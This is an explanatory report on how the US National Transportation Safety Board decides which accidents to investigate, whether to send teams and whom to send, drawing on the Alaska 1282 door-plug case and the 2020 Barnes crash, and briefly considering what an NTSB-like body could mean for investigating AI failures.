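# How the NTSB launches and leads accident investigations, and what could carry over to AI failures

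## What the NTSB is and what it investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US federal agency that investigates aviation, rail, highway, marine and pipeline accidents. For each accident it investigates, it determines a probable cause, which is its formal finding of why the accident happened. When it sees a way to prevent similar accidents, it also recommends changes to those who could make them, such as a regulator, manufacturer, airline or state government.

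The NTSB cannot order any of those changes. It has no authority to regulate equipment, personnel or operations, or to start enforcement action, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Other agencies hold those powers, mainly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the case of aircraft. If an accident turns out to be a criminal act, the FBI or local police take over as the lead investigators, according to *The Investigative Process*, an NTSB web page. Separately from its investigations, the NTSB hears appeals, much as a court would, from pilots and mariners whose certificates or licenses the FAA or the Coast Guard has acted against.

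### Why Congress made it independent

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* traces federal accident investigation to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made the Department of Commerce responsible for finding out why aircraft crashed. That responsibility passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940. In 1967 Congress gathered the federal transportation agencies into a new Department of Transportation and set up the NTSB inside it. The idea was that one organization with a clear mission could do more for safety than separate agencies for each mode of transportation.

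The NTSB was part of the Department of Transportation for only seven years. The department writes safety rules and operates parts of the transportation system, so its actions may have contributed to a crash the NTSB investigates. Congress moved the NTSB out of the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent" from any other. The FAA remains part of the department, and the NTSB regularly investigates accidents in which the FAA's work is in question.

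### What it investigates, and with how many people

The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident. In other modes of transportation, it investigates serious accidents or those that raise a wider safety issue. The table below shows the staffing and funding the NTSB requested for its investigative offices for fiscal year 2027.

| Office | What it investigates | Positions | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
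| Aviation | All civil aviation accidents, some accidents of government aircraft, some commercial space accidents | 133 | $39.9 million |
| Highway | Selected crashes, including some at rail crossings | 37 | $11.1 million |
| Marine | Major casualties, and accidents between a government vessel and a private one | 24 | $6.9 million |
| Railroad, pipeline and hazardous materials | Passenger train accidents; freight train and pipeline accidents with deaths or heavy damage; selected releases of hazardous materials | 50 | $15.3 million |

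*Media Resources*, the NTSB's guide for reporters, defines an aviation "accident" as an event in which a person dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft takes substantial damage, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. An event that falls short of this but affects safety, or could have, is an "incident", and the NTSB can choose whether to investigate it. Two airliners that nearly collide on a runway would be an incident.

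By its own count, the NTSB handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 60 accidents in all other modes combined. It doesn't send staff to the scene of most of them. In 2025 it sent staff to 242 domestic accidents, perhaps a fifth of a normal year's cases. The agency calls each such trip a launch. That year it also finished 1,436 investigation reports and issued 131 safety recommendations, 14 of them urgent.

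The NTSB does this work with a small staff. In the agency's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026), its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote that it had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, fewer than the 445 Congress had directed it to have. About a quarter of the staff could retire within a year. For fiscal year 2027 the president requested $187 million for the agency, including a one-time $42 million to move its headquarters. The remaining $145 million matches the 2026 level and would pay for a staff of 445. The agency supplements its staff by admitting airlines, manufacturers and other organizations to its investigations as parties, which supply technical knowledge that it would otherwise have to hire people to provide.

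### What a probable cause looks like

The probable cause of an accident can originate before the flight itself. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit doorway, tore out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to secure the plug were already missing when the airline took delivery of the aircraft.

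The NTSB traced the missing bolts to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing had a parts-removal process meant to document that workers put the bolts back after any rework, but the workers did not follow it consistently. The NTSB also cited the FAA's oversight as a contributing cause, because the FAA's surveillance and audits had not made Boeing fix repeated lapses of this kind. The agency issued 19 new recommendations to Boeing and the FAA.

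A probable cause assigns no legal blame, although this one will look to a lay reader as if it blames Boeing. The NTSB cannot fine a company or stop its production line, but it can put the whole chain of failures on the public record, including the part played by the regulator, the FAA. Before 1974, the NTSB and the FAA belonged to the same department, which would have made the FAA's part harder to write about.

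### From first notification to final report

Every investigation goes through the same stages, though they overlap. Investigators may start analyzing the weather while still waiting for an aircraft's logbooks, or find something odd in the engine data and go back to the manufacturer for more. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided in midair near Washington, DC, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The investigation that followed shows the stages in a major accident.

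When the NTSB learns of an accident, the managers responsible for that mode of transportation decide whether to launch.

Investigators then gather facts at the scene and elsewhere by documenting wreckage, interviewing people and collecting flight and maintenance records. About a month after an accident, the NTSB publishes a preliminary report, which contains facts but no analysis. It sometimes also holds a public hearing with sworn testimony. The hearing on the Washington collision lasted 33 hours over three days in the summer of 2025. Once fact-gathering is over, the agency opens the docket, a public file of interview transcripts, laboratory reports and other factual material.

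In the third stage, NTSB staff analyze the facts, work out the sequence of events and draft the report. The parties helped collect the evidence, but the agency alone does this work and develops the findings and the probable cause.

In most cases, the director of the office concerned can then adopt the report under delegated authority. The largest cases go to the Board for adoption, often at a public meeting. The Board took up the Washington collision on January 27, 2026, two days short of a year after it happened.

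The NTSB generally tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, depending on the complexity of the case and its investigators' workload. The door plug investigation took a little over 17 months. For a nonfatal hard landing in Georgia in September 2023, the NTSB lists a report date of February 2026, about 29 months after the accident.

The agency can warn people before it publishes its final report. On March 7, 2025, less than six weeks after the Washington collision, it issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA because a helicopter route passed too close to the path of aircraft using one of the airport's runways. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

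The last stage is advocacy, which has no fixed end. NTSB staff track what each recipient does with a recommendation and press for action. The final report on the Washington collision contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to an NTSB (2026) statement on a bill that Congress was drafting in response. Four months after that statement, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that Homendy was urging lawmakers to end a months-long standoff over competing measures.

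The NTSB's long-run record is better than that episode suggests. It has closed more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967 and counts 82% of them as implemented. That figure is impressive for an agency that can only make recommendations, but the NTSB itself judges whether a response was good enough. The percentage also leaves out recommendations that are still open, of which the NTSB counted 1,143 in September 2025.

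### Board members and career staff

"The NTSB" can mean either the Board, which has up to five political appointees, or the roughly 400 people who work under them. The president nominates Board members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. One member serves as chair and chief executive of the agency. The members vote on major reports and on recommendations, and they argue for those recommendations in public. In 2025 they adopted 18 reports, about one in eighty of the year's total, and office directors approved the rest.

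A Board member often travels to a major accident and speaks for the agency there, so the person the public sees is usually an appointee. But the NTSB tells reporters that Board members "are not investigators and do not lead the investigation". The investigator-in-charge, a senior career investigator, leads it. After the Washington collision, Homendy and other members faced the press together with the senior investigator overseeing the case, as the Associated Press reported in *A quick guide to the NTSB* (2025).

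Investigators and board members also tend to have different careers. Clint Johnson retired in 2026 as the agency's chief in Alaska, after nearly three decades with the agency and more than a thousand accident investigations (Naiden, 2026, *After nearly 3 decades with the agency, Alaska's NTSB chief retires*). Board members typically come from outside the agency. Among current members, Thomas Chapman was a lawyer on the staff of a Senate aviation subcommittee, and John DeLeeuw managed safety programs at American Airlines.

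In late 2026 the NTSB lists only three Board members: Homendy, Chapman and DeLeeuw. The vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire on October 2, less than five months after the Senate had confirmed him to a new term. Three members is the legal quorum (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*), so one more departure would leave the Board unable to carry out its duties. DeLeeuw's term ends on December 31, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*), but the Board could keep its quorum because federal law lets a member stay on until a successor takes the seat.

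The board is short of members partly because President Trump removed Alvin Brown in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026. The White House gave no reason for removing Brown and accused Inman of misconduct, which he denies. The 1974 act allows a president to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Brown sued with help from Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group.

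On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection from removal for commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. On October 31 a federal district judge applied that decision to the NTSB and ruled against Brown. The judge held that Board members wield executive power, so Congress cannot shield them from removal by the president, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Brown v. Deleeuw*.

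The NTSB is still independent of the Department of Transportation, which was the purpose of the 1974 act, but under the October ruling the president can remove without cause the board members who vote on its largest investigations. Career investigators have a different legal status, though their positions may not be fully secure. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, raises the possibility that the Supreme Court's reasoning could also affect civil service protections.

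### Why people who study AI failures look to it

When a complicated machine fails, the NTSB obtains the evidence, works out what went wrong and publishes the answer, though it neither built the machine nor regulates it. Many people would like to have something similar for AI. Some of the agency's own cases now involve automation. Its highway office investigates crashes of automated vehicles, and on October 27, 2026, the agency issued six recommendations on uncrewed surface vessels after investigating one owned by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The NTSB's *Newsroom* summary describes that vessel as difficult to detect and inadequately monitored.

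## How the NTSB decides whether to send a team

The NTSB can complete an accident investigation without any of its staff visiting the wreckage. For each accident, it decides whether to investigate, whether to send staff to the scene, and how thorough the investigation will be. Federal law often determines whether it must investigate, but the other two decisions are almost entirely up to the agency.

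People tend to confuse the decision to open a case with the decision to send a team, partly because the NTSB uses "launch" for both. On its web page about the investigative process, the agency writes that managers decide to "launch an investigation", meaning that they open a case, but the 242 launches it counted in 2025 were trips.

### What the law requires it to investigate

Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident, however small. The NTSB must also investigate accidents involving government aircraft, unless the armed forces or an intelligence agency operates them. It has no such duty for highway crashes and investigates only those it selects. It must investigate a pipeline accident if someone dies, or if the accident causes substantial property damage or significant environmental damage. It must also investigate major marine casualties, under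 regulations it writes jointly with the department that runs the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard usually leads those investigations.

Congress narrowed the NTSB's duty to investigate railroad accidents in May 2024, when it reauthorized the agency. Until then, the NTSB had to investigate every railroad accident that killed someone, caused substantial property damage or involved a passenger train. The law now excludes most collisions at road crossings and most accidents involving trespassers on the tracks, unless the NTSB chooses to investigate them. For example, the agency can decline to investigate when a freight train kills a driver at a crossing, but it must still investigate if a passenger train hits a truck there and a passenger is seriously injured.

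The NTSB largely did not carry out its old duty to investigate railroad accidents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2023), the NTSB reported 8,958 accidents in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 that it was legally required to investigate but did not. Railroad accidents made up 99% of them. Over the same five years, the agency carried out a little over 8,300 investigations of all kinds, fewer than the number of required investigations it skipped. Officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for some cases and saw little safety benefit in investigating others.

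After the 2024 change, the NTSB thanked Congress for letting it focus on the crossing and trespasser cases that offer the most safety benefit. GAO's railroad total combines trespasser deaths with freight and passenger train accidents, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the new wording closes.

The 2024 law also reworded the NTSB's power to investigate highway crashes. The NTSB used to select crashes "in cooperation with a State", which could suggest that it needed the state's agreement before it started. It now selects them "concurrent with any State investigation", which doesn't suggest that. The NTSB and the state must coordinate so that each gets timely access to the information it needs.

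The U.S. Code also requires the NTSB to investigate any other accident in the transportation of people or property if the Board decides that the accident is catastrophic, that it involves "problems of a recurring character", or that investigating it would serve the purposes of the statute. Because the Board makes that decision, this requirement works more like a power than a duty. It depends on severity and recurrence rather than the type of vehicle, so it is a natural model for a test of when to investigate AI failures.

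Where the agency has a choice, its officials told GAO that they ask four questions:

- Does the accident raise national safety issues, or only issues specific to the site?
- Does it involve emerging technologies or safety issues, or anything on the NTSB's Most Wanted List, its published list of priority safety improvements?
- Could an investigation lead to recommendations, and could the NTSB's involvement bring about change?
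- Does the agency have the staff?

The NTSB sometimes opens a case late, after another authority's investigation has turned up a critical safety issue.

The statute does not require the NTSB to send anyone to an accident site. The NTSB must establish the facts and the probable cause, but it can have others investigate the accident "in detail the Board prescribes". It needs that latitude because it has to take on every civil aircraft accident in the country.

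### From the first call to the launch decision

The process usually starts with a report from the aircraft's operator. Part 830 of the NTSB's regulations, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR), requires the operator to notify the nearest NTSB office of an accident "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". The same rule applies if an aircraft is overdue and the operator believes it has had an accident.

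Operators must also report a list of serious incidents in which nobody may have been hurt at all. The list includes:

- a fire in flight
- a failure of the flight controls
- an engine that throws debris anywhere but out of the exhaust
- the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays
- an airline landing on the wrong runway or on a taxiway
- a collision-avoidance alert that the crew had to follow to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft

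The NTSB therefore hears about many events that it has no duty to investigate, and can pick out the near misses that interest it.

The notification should give the aircraft's type and position, the number of people aboard, killed and seriously injured, the weather, the damage as far as the operator knows it, and any dangerous cargo. A phone call is enough at first, according to the NTSB's *Report a Transportation Accident*. After an accident, the operator has ten days to file a written report.

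Early information can leave it unclear whether an event counts as an accident. Under part 830, a serious injury includes one that puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, and nobody can know on the first evening how long a hospital stay will last. Substantial damage is damage that affects the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally need a major repair. It excludes the failure of a single engine, and damage to tires, brakes or wingtips. The NTSB tells reporters that when no one has died or been seriously injured, it may take several days to establish whether the damage is substantial.

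Part 830 gives officials some time to decide whether to send a team, because it requires evidence to be preserved. Until the NTSB takes custody of the wreckage, nobody may disturb it except to rescue people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. The operator must also keep all its records about the accident, including recordings and internal memoranda.

The call goes to the Response Operations Center in Washington, where watch officers are on duty around the clock, according to the NTSB's *Office of the Managing Director*. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), a staff guide to major aviation investigations, gives the fullest published account of what happens next. GAO reported in 2023 that all NTSB investigations must follow a newer manual, which covers every mode of transportation and which officials keep updated. The 2002 manual is still useful for its detail,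 and later accounts match it in outline.

| Step | 2002 manual | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the call | A Communications Center | The Response Operations Center |
| Who hears next | The investigator-in-charge on duty and the chief of the Major Investigations Division, who informs the director of aviation safety | Senior officials, who get a text giving 15 minutes' notice of a conference call |
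| Who decides on a go-team | The director or deputy director of aviation safety, in consultation with the chairman, the executive or managing director, or both | "Modal leadership", on the NTSB's current web page; "key NTSB officials", in a former chairman's account |
| Whether a Board member goes | The member on call decides, after the decision to launch | Officials decide on the same call |

Robert Sumwalt sat on the Board from 2006 to 2021 and chaired it for the last four of those years. In an article for Informa Markets, a business publisher, he describes a "Chairman's Call" in which officials review what they know and decide whether to send a full go-team and whether a Board member will go with it. They may then hold another call to decide the team's size, its travel, and the support it needs from offices such as media relations and general counsel. During business hours they meet in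 a situation room at headquarters, but most calls seem to come at other times, including one that reached Sumwalt at 2 am.

Officials have very little information at this stage, and the 2002 manual warns that first reports will often be incomplete and wrong. According to a checklist attached to the manual, the investigator-in-charge should obtain the time, the location, the casualties, details of the aircraft, and the weather and terrain at the site, and then help senior staff choose the team. *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), the NTSB's guide for companies, describes the whole step as a quick evaluation of the level of response.

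It isn't entirely clear who makes the final decision. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lets the directors of the aviation, highway and railroad offices, who are career managers, order an investigation into any transportation accident. The 2002 manual likewise leaves the go-team decision to the aviation director. But the chair takes part in both the 2002 version and Sumwalt's, and the later call has the chair's title in its name. The chair, a presidential appointee, therefore has at least a strong influence on which accidents get a full team, although the investigator-in-charge runs the work from then on.

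Most aviation cases probably never reach a Chairman's Call. Regional offices in Anchorage, Seattle, Denver and Washington investigate many of them, and for a small aircraft the practical question is whether one investigator should drive or fly to the site. In 2002 a regional office had to alert headquarters only if the accident involved:

- an airline, commuter or air taxi flight
- a widely recognized public figure or official
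- a fatal midair collision, or a collision involving air traffic control
- a matter of "potentially high public interest"

The manual said that, outside working hours, staff were to leave immediately for the scene of such an accident. The regional investigator would secure the site until the go-team arrived, a job the agency calls a stakedown.

### How deep to go

The NTSB ranks its aviation investigations in four classes. The descriptions below come from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Classification*, which it last updated in October 2024.

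| Class | Kind of case | Travel | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very significant accidents, generally involving airliners or other large aircraft in commercial operation | A large team usually travels and spends considerable time at the scene | Comprehensive; Board members may debate it in public |
| 2 | Broad cases that may involve very complex systems, several organizations, or poor control of risks by companies and the regulator | Not specified | Comprehensive, with probable cause and contributing factors |
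| 3 | Cases that may reveal safety issues underlying the accident | The team may travel, or do everything remotely | Probable cause and contributing factors |
| 4 | Simple cases, often with well-known circumstances | Generally none, though the investigator-in-charge sometimes goes | Probable cause only, within six months |

The NTSB explains that many accidents have similar causes, and that investigators may learn nothing new from studying another one in detail. A private pilot running out of fuel and landing in a field would plausibly be a class 4 case. The agency still has to give the public a probable cause, but it can determine one from records, photographs and interviews.

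An investigation's class can change if investigators find an unexpected safety issue, but a remote investigation of a seemingly routine crash has fewer chances to find one. The class also doesn't indicate whether anyone visited the scene, because an investigator may travel to a class 4 accident and not to a class 3 accident.

The NTSB has good reason to keep most investigations small. GAO reported that the average investigation took 18.7 months in 2016 and 21.6 months in 2020. Since 2024, whenever a report is unfinished two years after the accident, the NTSB must explain why to two congressional committees and then update them every 90 days. Congress intended the rule to speed up reports, but it also gives managers a reason to prefer less thorough classes of investigation, such as class 4, with its six-month reports.

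### What officials weigh before they travel

Featherston and Sterman, in *Fly By*, an investigation for the news program InvestigateTV, obtained the factors that bear on travel from an agency spokesperson and an NTSB manual for regional investigations. They are:

- what type of aircraft it was and where the wreckage lies
- how many people died and how badly others were hurt
- whether the public or the media are likely to take an interest
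- how well known the people aboard are
- whether the accident touches on a safety issue the agency already knows about, or on something Board members care about
- whether a good deal is already known about the probable cause

The list has no weights or thresholds. Joe Sedor, the chief technical advisor in the NTSB's aviation office, told the reporters that the agency looks at each accident individually because each has unique aspects. Some of the factors presumably count against a trip. For example, an investigator has less reason to go if the pilot survives and describes running out of fuel.

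Staffing limits how often the NTSB can send a team. Featherston and Sterman put the investigative staff at fewer than 100. Sedor gave the aviation office's total as about 120, and the office's yearly caseload is ten times that number. Travel to accidents also takes up investigators' time beyond the days at the scene, because the specialists who might go have to take turns on call, and the NTSB expects them to be reachable 24 hours a day during those turns.

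### How often investigators travel

To find out how often the NTSB sends investigators, Featherston and Sterman worked with the Arnolt Center for Investigative Reporting to download the agency's records of every aviation event in the United States from 2015 through 2023. Two letters in each case number show the initial level of response. "FA" marks a field investigation, in which at least one investigator travels. "MA" marks a major investigation, in which a Board member also travels. "LA" marks a limited investigation, in which the NTSB coordinates remotely and someone else collects the evidence.

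On average, the NTSB marked 14.1% of each year's cases for on-scene work. That low share is less surprising given that nobody had more than minor injuries in about 70% of the events. But there were also 215 fatal crashes in an average year. If the NTSB handles about 1,200 cases a year, 14.1% is roughly 170, so some fatal crashes would not have been marked for on-scene work.

The NTSB can expand or scale back its response after the initial code is assigned, so the researchers read the published report on every fatal event and recorded whether it stated that the NTSB had traveled to the scene. They sorted the reports into "Yes", "No" and "Unclear", using "No" only where the report explicitly stated that the NTSB had not traveled there. By that measure, the NTSB did not travel to at least 21.8% of fatal events a year on average.

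The pandemic raised the average considerably. In 2020 the NTSB did not travel to 77.3% of fatal events. If 21.8% is a simple average of nine yearly rates, the other eight years average about 15%, or roughly one fatal crash in seven. The reporters' summary of "roughly 1 in 5" is therefore too high for a normal year. However, their method can only undercount absences, because some of the unclear cases must also be absences.

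When the NTSB doesn't go to the scene, others do the work there, often FAA inspectors. The NTSB keeps formal control. "We do not delegate the investigation," Sedor said. But John Goglia, who spent almost a decade on the Board, told the reporters that the NTSB risks missing critical details when it isn't there, and disputed that an FAA inspector's work is equivalent to an NTSB investigator's.

FAA and NTSB investigators need different qualifications. Under an agreement between the agencies, an FAA employee standing in for the NTSB at a scene must be at least an aviation safety inspector and have taken a basic course in accident investigation. An NTSB job posting asked for experience leading or taking part in several complex investigations. The FAA also has a conflict of interest, because its oversight may be part of the cause, as it was in the door plug case. This hardly matters when a plane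 runs out of fuel and crashes in a field, but matters a good deal when the aircraft's maintenance or certification is in doubt, and no one can be sure at the outset which kind of crash they have.

### Two decisions compared

The door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 on a Friday evening in January 2024. All 177 people aboard survived. NTSB investigators were in Portland examining the aircraft less than 22 hours later.

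With no deaths and only minor injuries, the event counted as an accident only if the damage was substantial. A hole in the side of a pressurized cabin would probably qualify, and nearly all the other factors also favored sending a team. The aircraft was a large airliner on a scheduled flight, which in 2002 would have required the regional office to alert headquarters. It was at an airport, in one piece. Any defect might also have existed in other aircraft of the same model, so finding it could protect many more people than those on board. The investigation led to recommendations for both Boeing and the FAA.

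On October 2, 2020, Steve Barnes, a prominent personal injury lawyer, was flying home to Buffalo, New York, with his niece Elizabeth. He had picked her up in New Hampshire to bring her to his mother's 90th birthday party. Controllers lost contact with the single-engine plane for 25 minutes. When one reached Barnes again and asked if everything was okay, he said it was. Shortly afterward the plane went into a steep spiral and hit the ground about 17 miles short of the airport, killing them both.

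The NTSB did not send a team. It told news outlets at the time that its decision "included assessment of COVID-19 risks". The next day two members of Congress from New York, a Republican and a Democrat, wrote to Sumwalt, then the chairman, urging him to send investigators. The agency did not change its decision. Its staff looked at the recovered wreckage about six weeks later.

The pandemic explains only part of this. Federal guidance still allowed "mission critical" travel, including for safety investigations, and NTSB investigators traveled to a fatal crash in Alabama five days after the Barnes crash. Sedor said the agency sent people when it needed to, and that the pandemic was "one more thing we had to think about". Even so, the timing probably mattered more than anything about the crash. Outside 2020, reports recorded an investigator's absence at only about 15% of fatal crashes, so in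 an ordinary year an investigator would more likely than not have gone to Buffalo.

The final report took most of two years. It found no sign of structural or mechanical failure and no weather problem, and listed the probable cause as the pilot's failure to keep control "for undetermined reasons". Ellen Sturm, Barnes's partner, told the reporters that something mechanical could have gone wrong and that investigators should have recovered the wreckage themselves. Sedor said he believed the agency had determined the cause just as it would have on scene, and had lost no information.

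Sedor may be right. The impact left a crater 15 feet deep, and an investigator at the site on the first day might have learned no more. But his claim is hard to test, and the undetermined cause is weak support for it. Goglia's worry about missed details applies most to crashes like this one, where the pilot died and neither the radio calls nor the weather explains the dive.

### Does publicity decide?

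Some of the NTSB's critics suspect that it follows media coverage when deciding where to send teams, and the written criteria give that suspicion some support. The factors that Featherston and Sterman published include media attention and the fame of those aboard. GAO separately reported that the agency's offices consider media coverage, deaths and safety issues of interest when they select accidents. The 2002 manual shows that prominent people and public interest have been factors for at least two decades.

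NTSB officials told InvestigateTV that they give priority to events likely to produce safety recommendations for the whole industry. The four questions they described to GAO are consistent with this, since none is about publicity. The published description of the investigation classes also puts learning first.

The two cases do little to settle whether publicity or the prospect of safety lessons drives the NTSB's decisions. Alaska 1282 was a huge news story and an obvious chance to learn about a widely used aircraft, so the NTSB would have sent a team for either reason. The Barnes crash is harder for the critics to explain. It involved two deaths, a locally famous pilot and a plea from Congress, so an agency driven by publicity would be expected to send a team. The NTSB's decision not to send one fits its own account, because the little known on the first day suggested that a private plane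 with no known defect was less likely to yield a lesson for the industry. But the NTSB stayed away from most fatal crashes that year, so this one refusal is weak evidence.

A better test would check whether investigators traveled more often to small-plane crashes with a well-known person aboard than to similar crashes without one. InvestigateTV's study did not make this comparison. Its figures show how often the agency stayed away, but not why. The reporters sent the NTSB a list of fatal crashes it had not visited, several of them outside the pandemic. The agency did not explain what had influenced those decisions, so its own claim about priorities is just as hard to check.

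The NTSB also has legitimate reasons to consider publicity. The 2002 manual calls an early NTSB presence "essential" for showing the news media, local authorities and the public that the agency is in charge of the investigation. People may also pay more attention to the agency's recommendations after a widely publicized accident, which is relevant to the question about effecting change that officials described to GAO. Both reasons are much stronger for an airliner accident than for one involving a celebrity's private plane.

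On this evidence, publicity probably tips some close decisions, but there is no good sign that it regularly outweighs deaths or safety value. The agency could largely answer the criticism by publishing a sentence or two explaining each decision not to visit a fatal crash. Based on the study's figures, that would mean a few dozen explanations in an ordinary year.

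## Who is on the go-team and what happens in the first day

The NTSB keeps an investigator-in-charge and a set of specialists on call at all times, and it changes them every week. So when officials decide to send a full team to an accident, they already know who most of its members will be.

### The duty roster

When Robert Sumwalt was on the Board, each on-call turn ran from 5 pm Monday to 5 pm the following Monday, according to his article for Informa Markets. Everyone on duty has to be reachable around the clock. Under the NTSB's 2002 manual, they had to be able to reach the airport within about two hours of hearing about an accident, at any time of day. Staff who lived too far away to go home first had to bring clothes to the office during their week. The manual also required staff on call to test their pagers and to give colleagues other phone numbers before traveling.

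The roster was a spreadsheet with phone and pager numbers for everyone on standby and their division chiefs. It also listed the Board members and the heads of the offices that support a launch. The agency issued a new roster each week, and another whenever duty officers changed or a team left. It sent copies to the FAA's command center, which might have to find an airplane, and to the State Department's aviation office.

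Most members of the go-team do not keep a packed suitcase, according to the NTSB's current web page on the team, because they can't know whether they will be going to Florida or Alaska. They do keep the tools of their trade and safety equipment such as hard hats, goggles and steel-toed shoes. The investigator-in-charge had a longer list in 2002. A checklist in the appendixes to the NTSB's manual includes:

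- a gym bag at the office with two days of clean clothes
- three weeks' supply of medicine
- an official passport and a personal one
- at least 50 business cards
- a paper copy of the speech that opens the investigation

Board members also take turns on the roster. Sumwalt went on 36 go-team launches in 15 years, or two to three a year. If five members shared the duty evenly, each would have been on call about ten weeks a year. At that rate, roughly three out of four of his on-call weeks probably passed without a launch. He still had to be ready for a call, and more than once he was doing laundry when he should have been leaving the house.

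In 2002, the NTSB's Major Investigations Division supplied the go-team's investigator-in-charge, while other divisions of the aviation office and the research and engineering office supplied specialists and laboratory support. Regional investigators could fill gaps and sometimes served as the investigator-in-charge. Trainees went along as group members, and another NTSB employee supervised them.

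### What each specialist documents

Each specialist on the team is responsible for one clearly defined part of the investigation and chairs the working group for it. The airline, the manufacturers and other parties supply most of the group's members. The NTSB gives these as examples of its aviation specialties:

| Specialty | What the specialist documents |
|---|---|
| Operations | The history of the flight, and the crew's duties for as many days beforehand as seem relevant |
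| Structures | The wreckage of the airframe and the accident scene, including impact angles that help show the plane's course and attitude before it hit |
| Powerplants | Engines, propellers and engine accessories |
| Systems | Hydraulic, electrical and pneumatic components, instruments and flight controls |
| Air traffic control | Radar and other tracking data, and what controllers and pilots said to each other |
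| Weather | Data for a broad area around the scene, from the National Weather Service and sometimes from local TV stations |
| Human performance | Possible sources of human error, such as fatigue, medication, alcohol, training, workload and the design of equipment |
| Survival factors | Impact forces, injuries, the evacuation, local emergency planning and the rescue |

The full team in the 2002 manual had 13 specialties. The additional ones were maintenance records, aircraft performance, metallurgy, the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder. The agency could also form groups to interview witnesses or study how the airport's firefighters responded. A major investigation could involve more than 100 technical specialists, including the parties' people.

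The teams that work on the two flight recorders assemble at headquarters in Washington, where they can download the data as soon as the recorders arrive from the scene. The groups at the scene may stay for a few days to several weeks. Some then travel to examine evidence elsewhere. For example, the powerplants group might watch a manufacturer take an engine apart, and the operations group might visit the airline's training base.

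Rail and highway teams have fewer groups but work the same way. At a railroad accident, locomotive engineers, signal specialists and track engineers head the groups. A highway team includes a mechanical expert on trucks or buses and a highway engineer. The weather, human performance and survival factors specialists go to accidents of all kinds, so the NTSB could need the same people for a rail accident and an airliner crash in the same week.

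### People who travel but do not investigate

A major launch also includes a Board member, a public affairs officer and a family assistance specialist, none of whom investigates the accident. The Board member speaks for the agency and meets families and elected officials. The public affairs officer arranges the briefings and answers reporters' questions.

The go-team includes a family-assistance specialist because of two laws, passed in 1996 for aviation disasters and in 2008 for passenger rail disasters. The 2002 manual describes an office whose staff had backgrounds in law enforcement, mental health and forensic anthropology, among other fields. They coordinated federal help with identifying victims, counseling relatives and translating for foreign families. They also briefed the families for about an hour and a half every day.

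The manual kept family support separate from the investigation. Family-support staff were not to interfere with investigators, and the two staffs were supposed to stay in different hotels. Their information still had to match, so family-support staff checked the facts with the investigator-in-charge before each briefing. Families were to hear the facts no later than the press.

That can go wrong before the team even leaves. Sumwalt's teams often gave what he calls a "plant the flag" briefing outside the FAA's hangar before departure. They usually had nothing new to announce and did it mainly to give television stations footage for the day. At one of these briefings, after an engine failure on Southwest Airlines flight 1380 in 2018, he mentioned that a passenger had died, not realizing that nobody had made the death public, and then saw himself on the news when he walked into the hangar's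 waiting room.

### Choosing a team from thin facts

Officials have to pick the team while early reports are incomplete and often wrong. Under the 2002 manual, they start with the investigation's probable scope and workload. They also consider the weather, how busy the specialists already are, and many of the factors used to decide whether to travel at all.

The manual gives three examples of how the type of accident determines who goes. A runway collision usually calls for the air traffic control and operations specialists, and possibly a human performance specialist. If there may have been poor visibility, icing or thunderstorms, the team needs a weather specialist. If there is evidence of a probable malfunction, it needs specialists in structures, systems, powerplants and maintenance records.

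One accident can require several kinds of specialists. Suppose the first report is that a commuter plane has hit another aircraft on a runway in fog. The team needs specialists in air traffic control and operations because of the collision, and in weather because of the fog. If someone then passes on a rumor that the pilot had complained about the brakes, officials have to decide whether to add people who can examine the aircraft, without knowing whether the rumor is true.

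If it is still unclear whether the team needs a specialty, the manual's rule is to request the specialist, and the investigator-in-charge can release anyone who proves unnecessary. The manual gives no reason for this rule, but leaving out a needed specialist seems much worse than sending an unneeded one. An unneeded specialist loses a few days, whereas some evidence may be gone before a missing one can get there. Ice on a wing is one example, and the investigator-in-charge's checklist includes "ice shapes" among the perishable evidence to collect on arrival.

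For large airliners and "new generation" aircraft, the manual normally calls for a large team whatever the circumstances. For smaller accidents, officials can send a partial team in which each person covers several subjects. One airworthiness group chairman might take structures, systems, powerplants and maintenance records, while an operations group chairman takes operations, air traffic control, weather and human performance. The investigator-in-charge might also have to cover a subject. In the commuter plane example, two people could cover everything on the list, though neither would be an expert in all of it.

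### Holding the scene until the team arrives

Even a team that gets to the airport within two hours won't reach most accidents until much later in the day. Until then, the nearest regional office does the stakedown. In 2002, it typically sent at least one investigator straight to the scene while a colleague handled the phones from the office or home.

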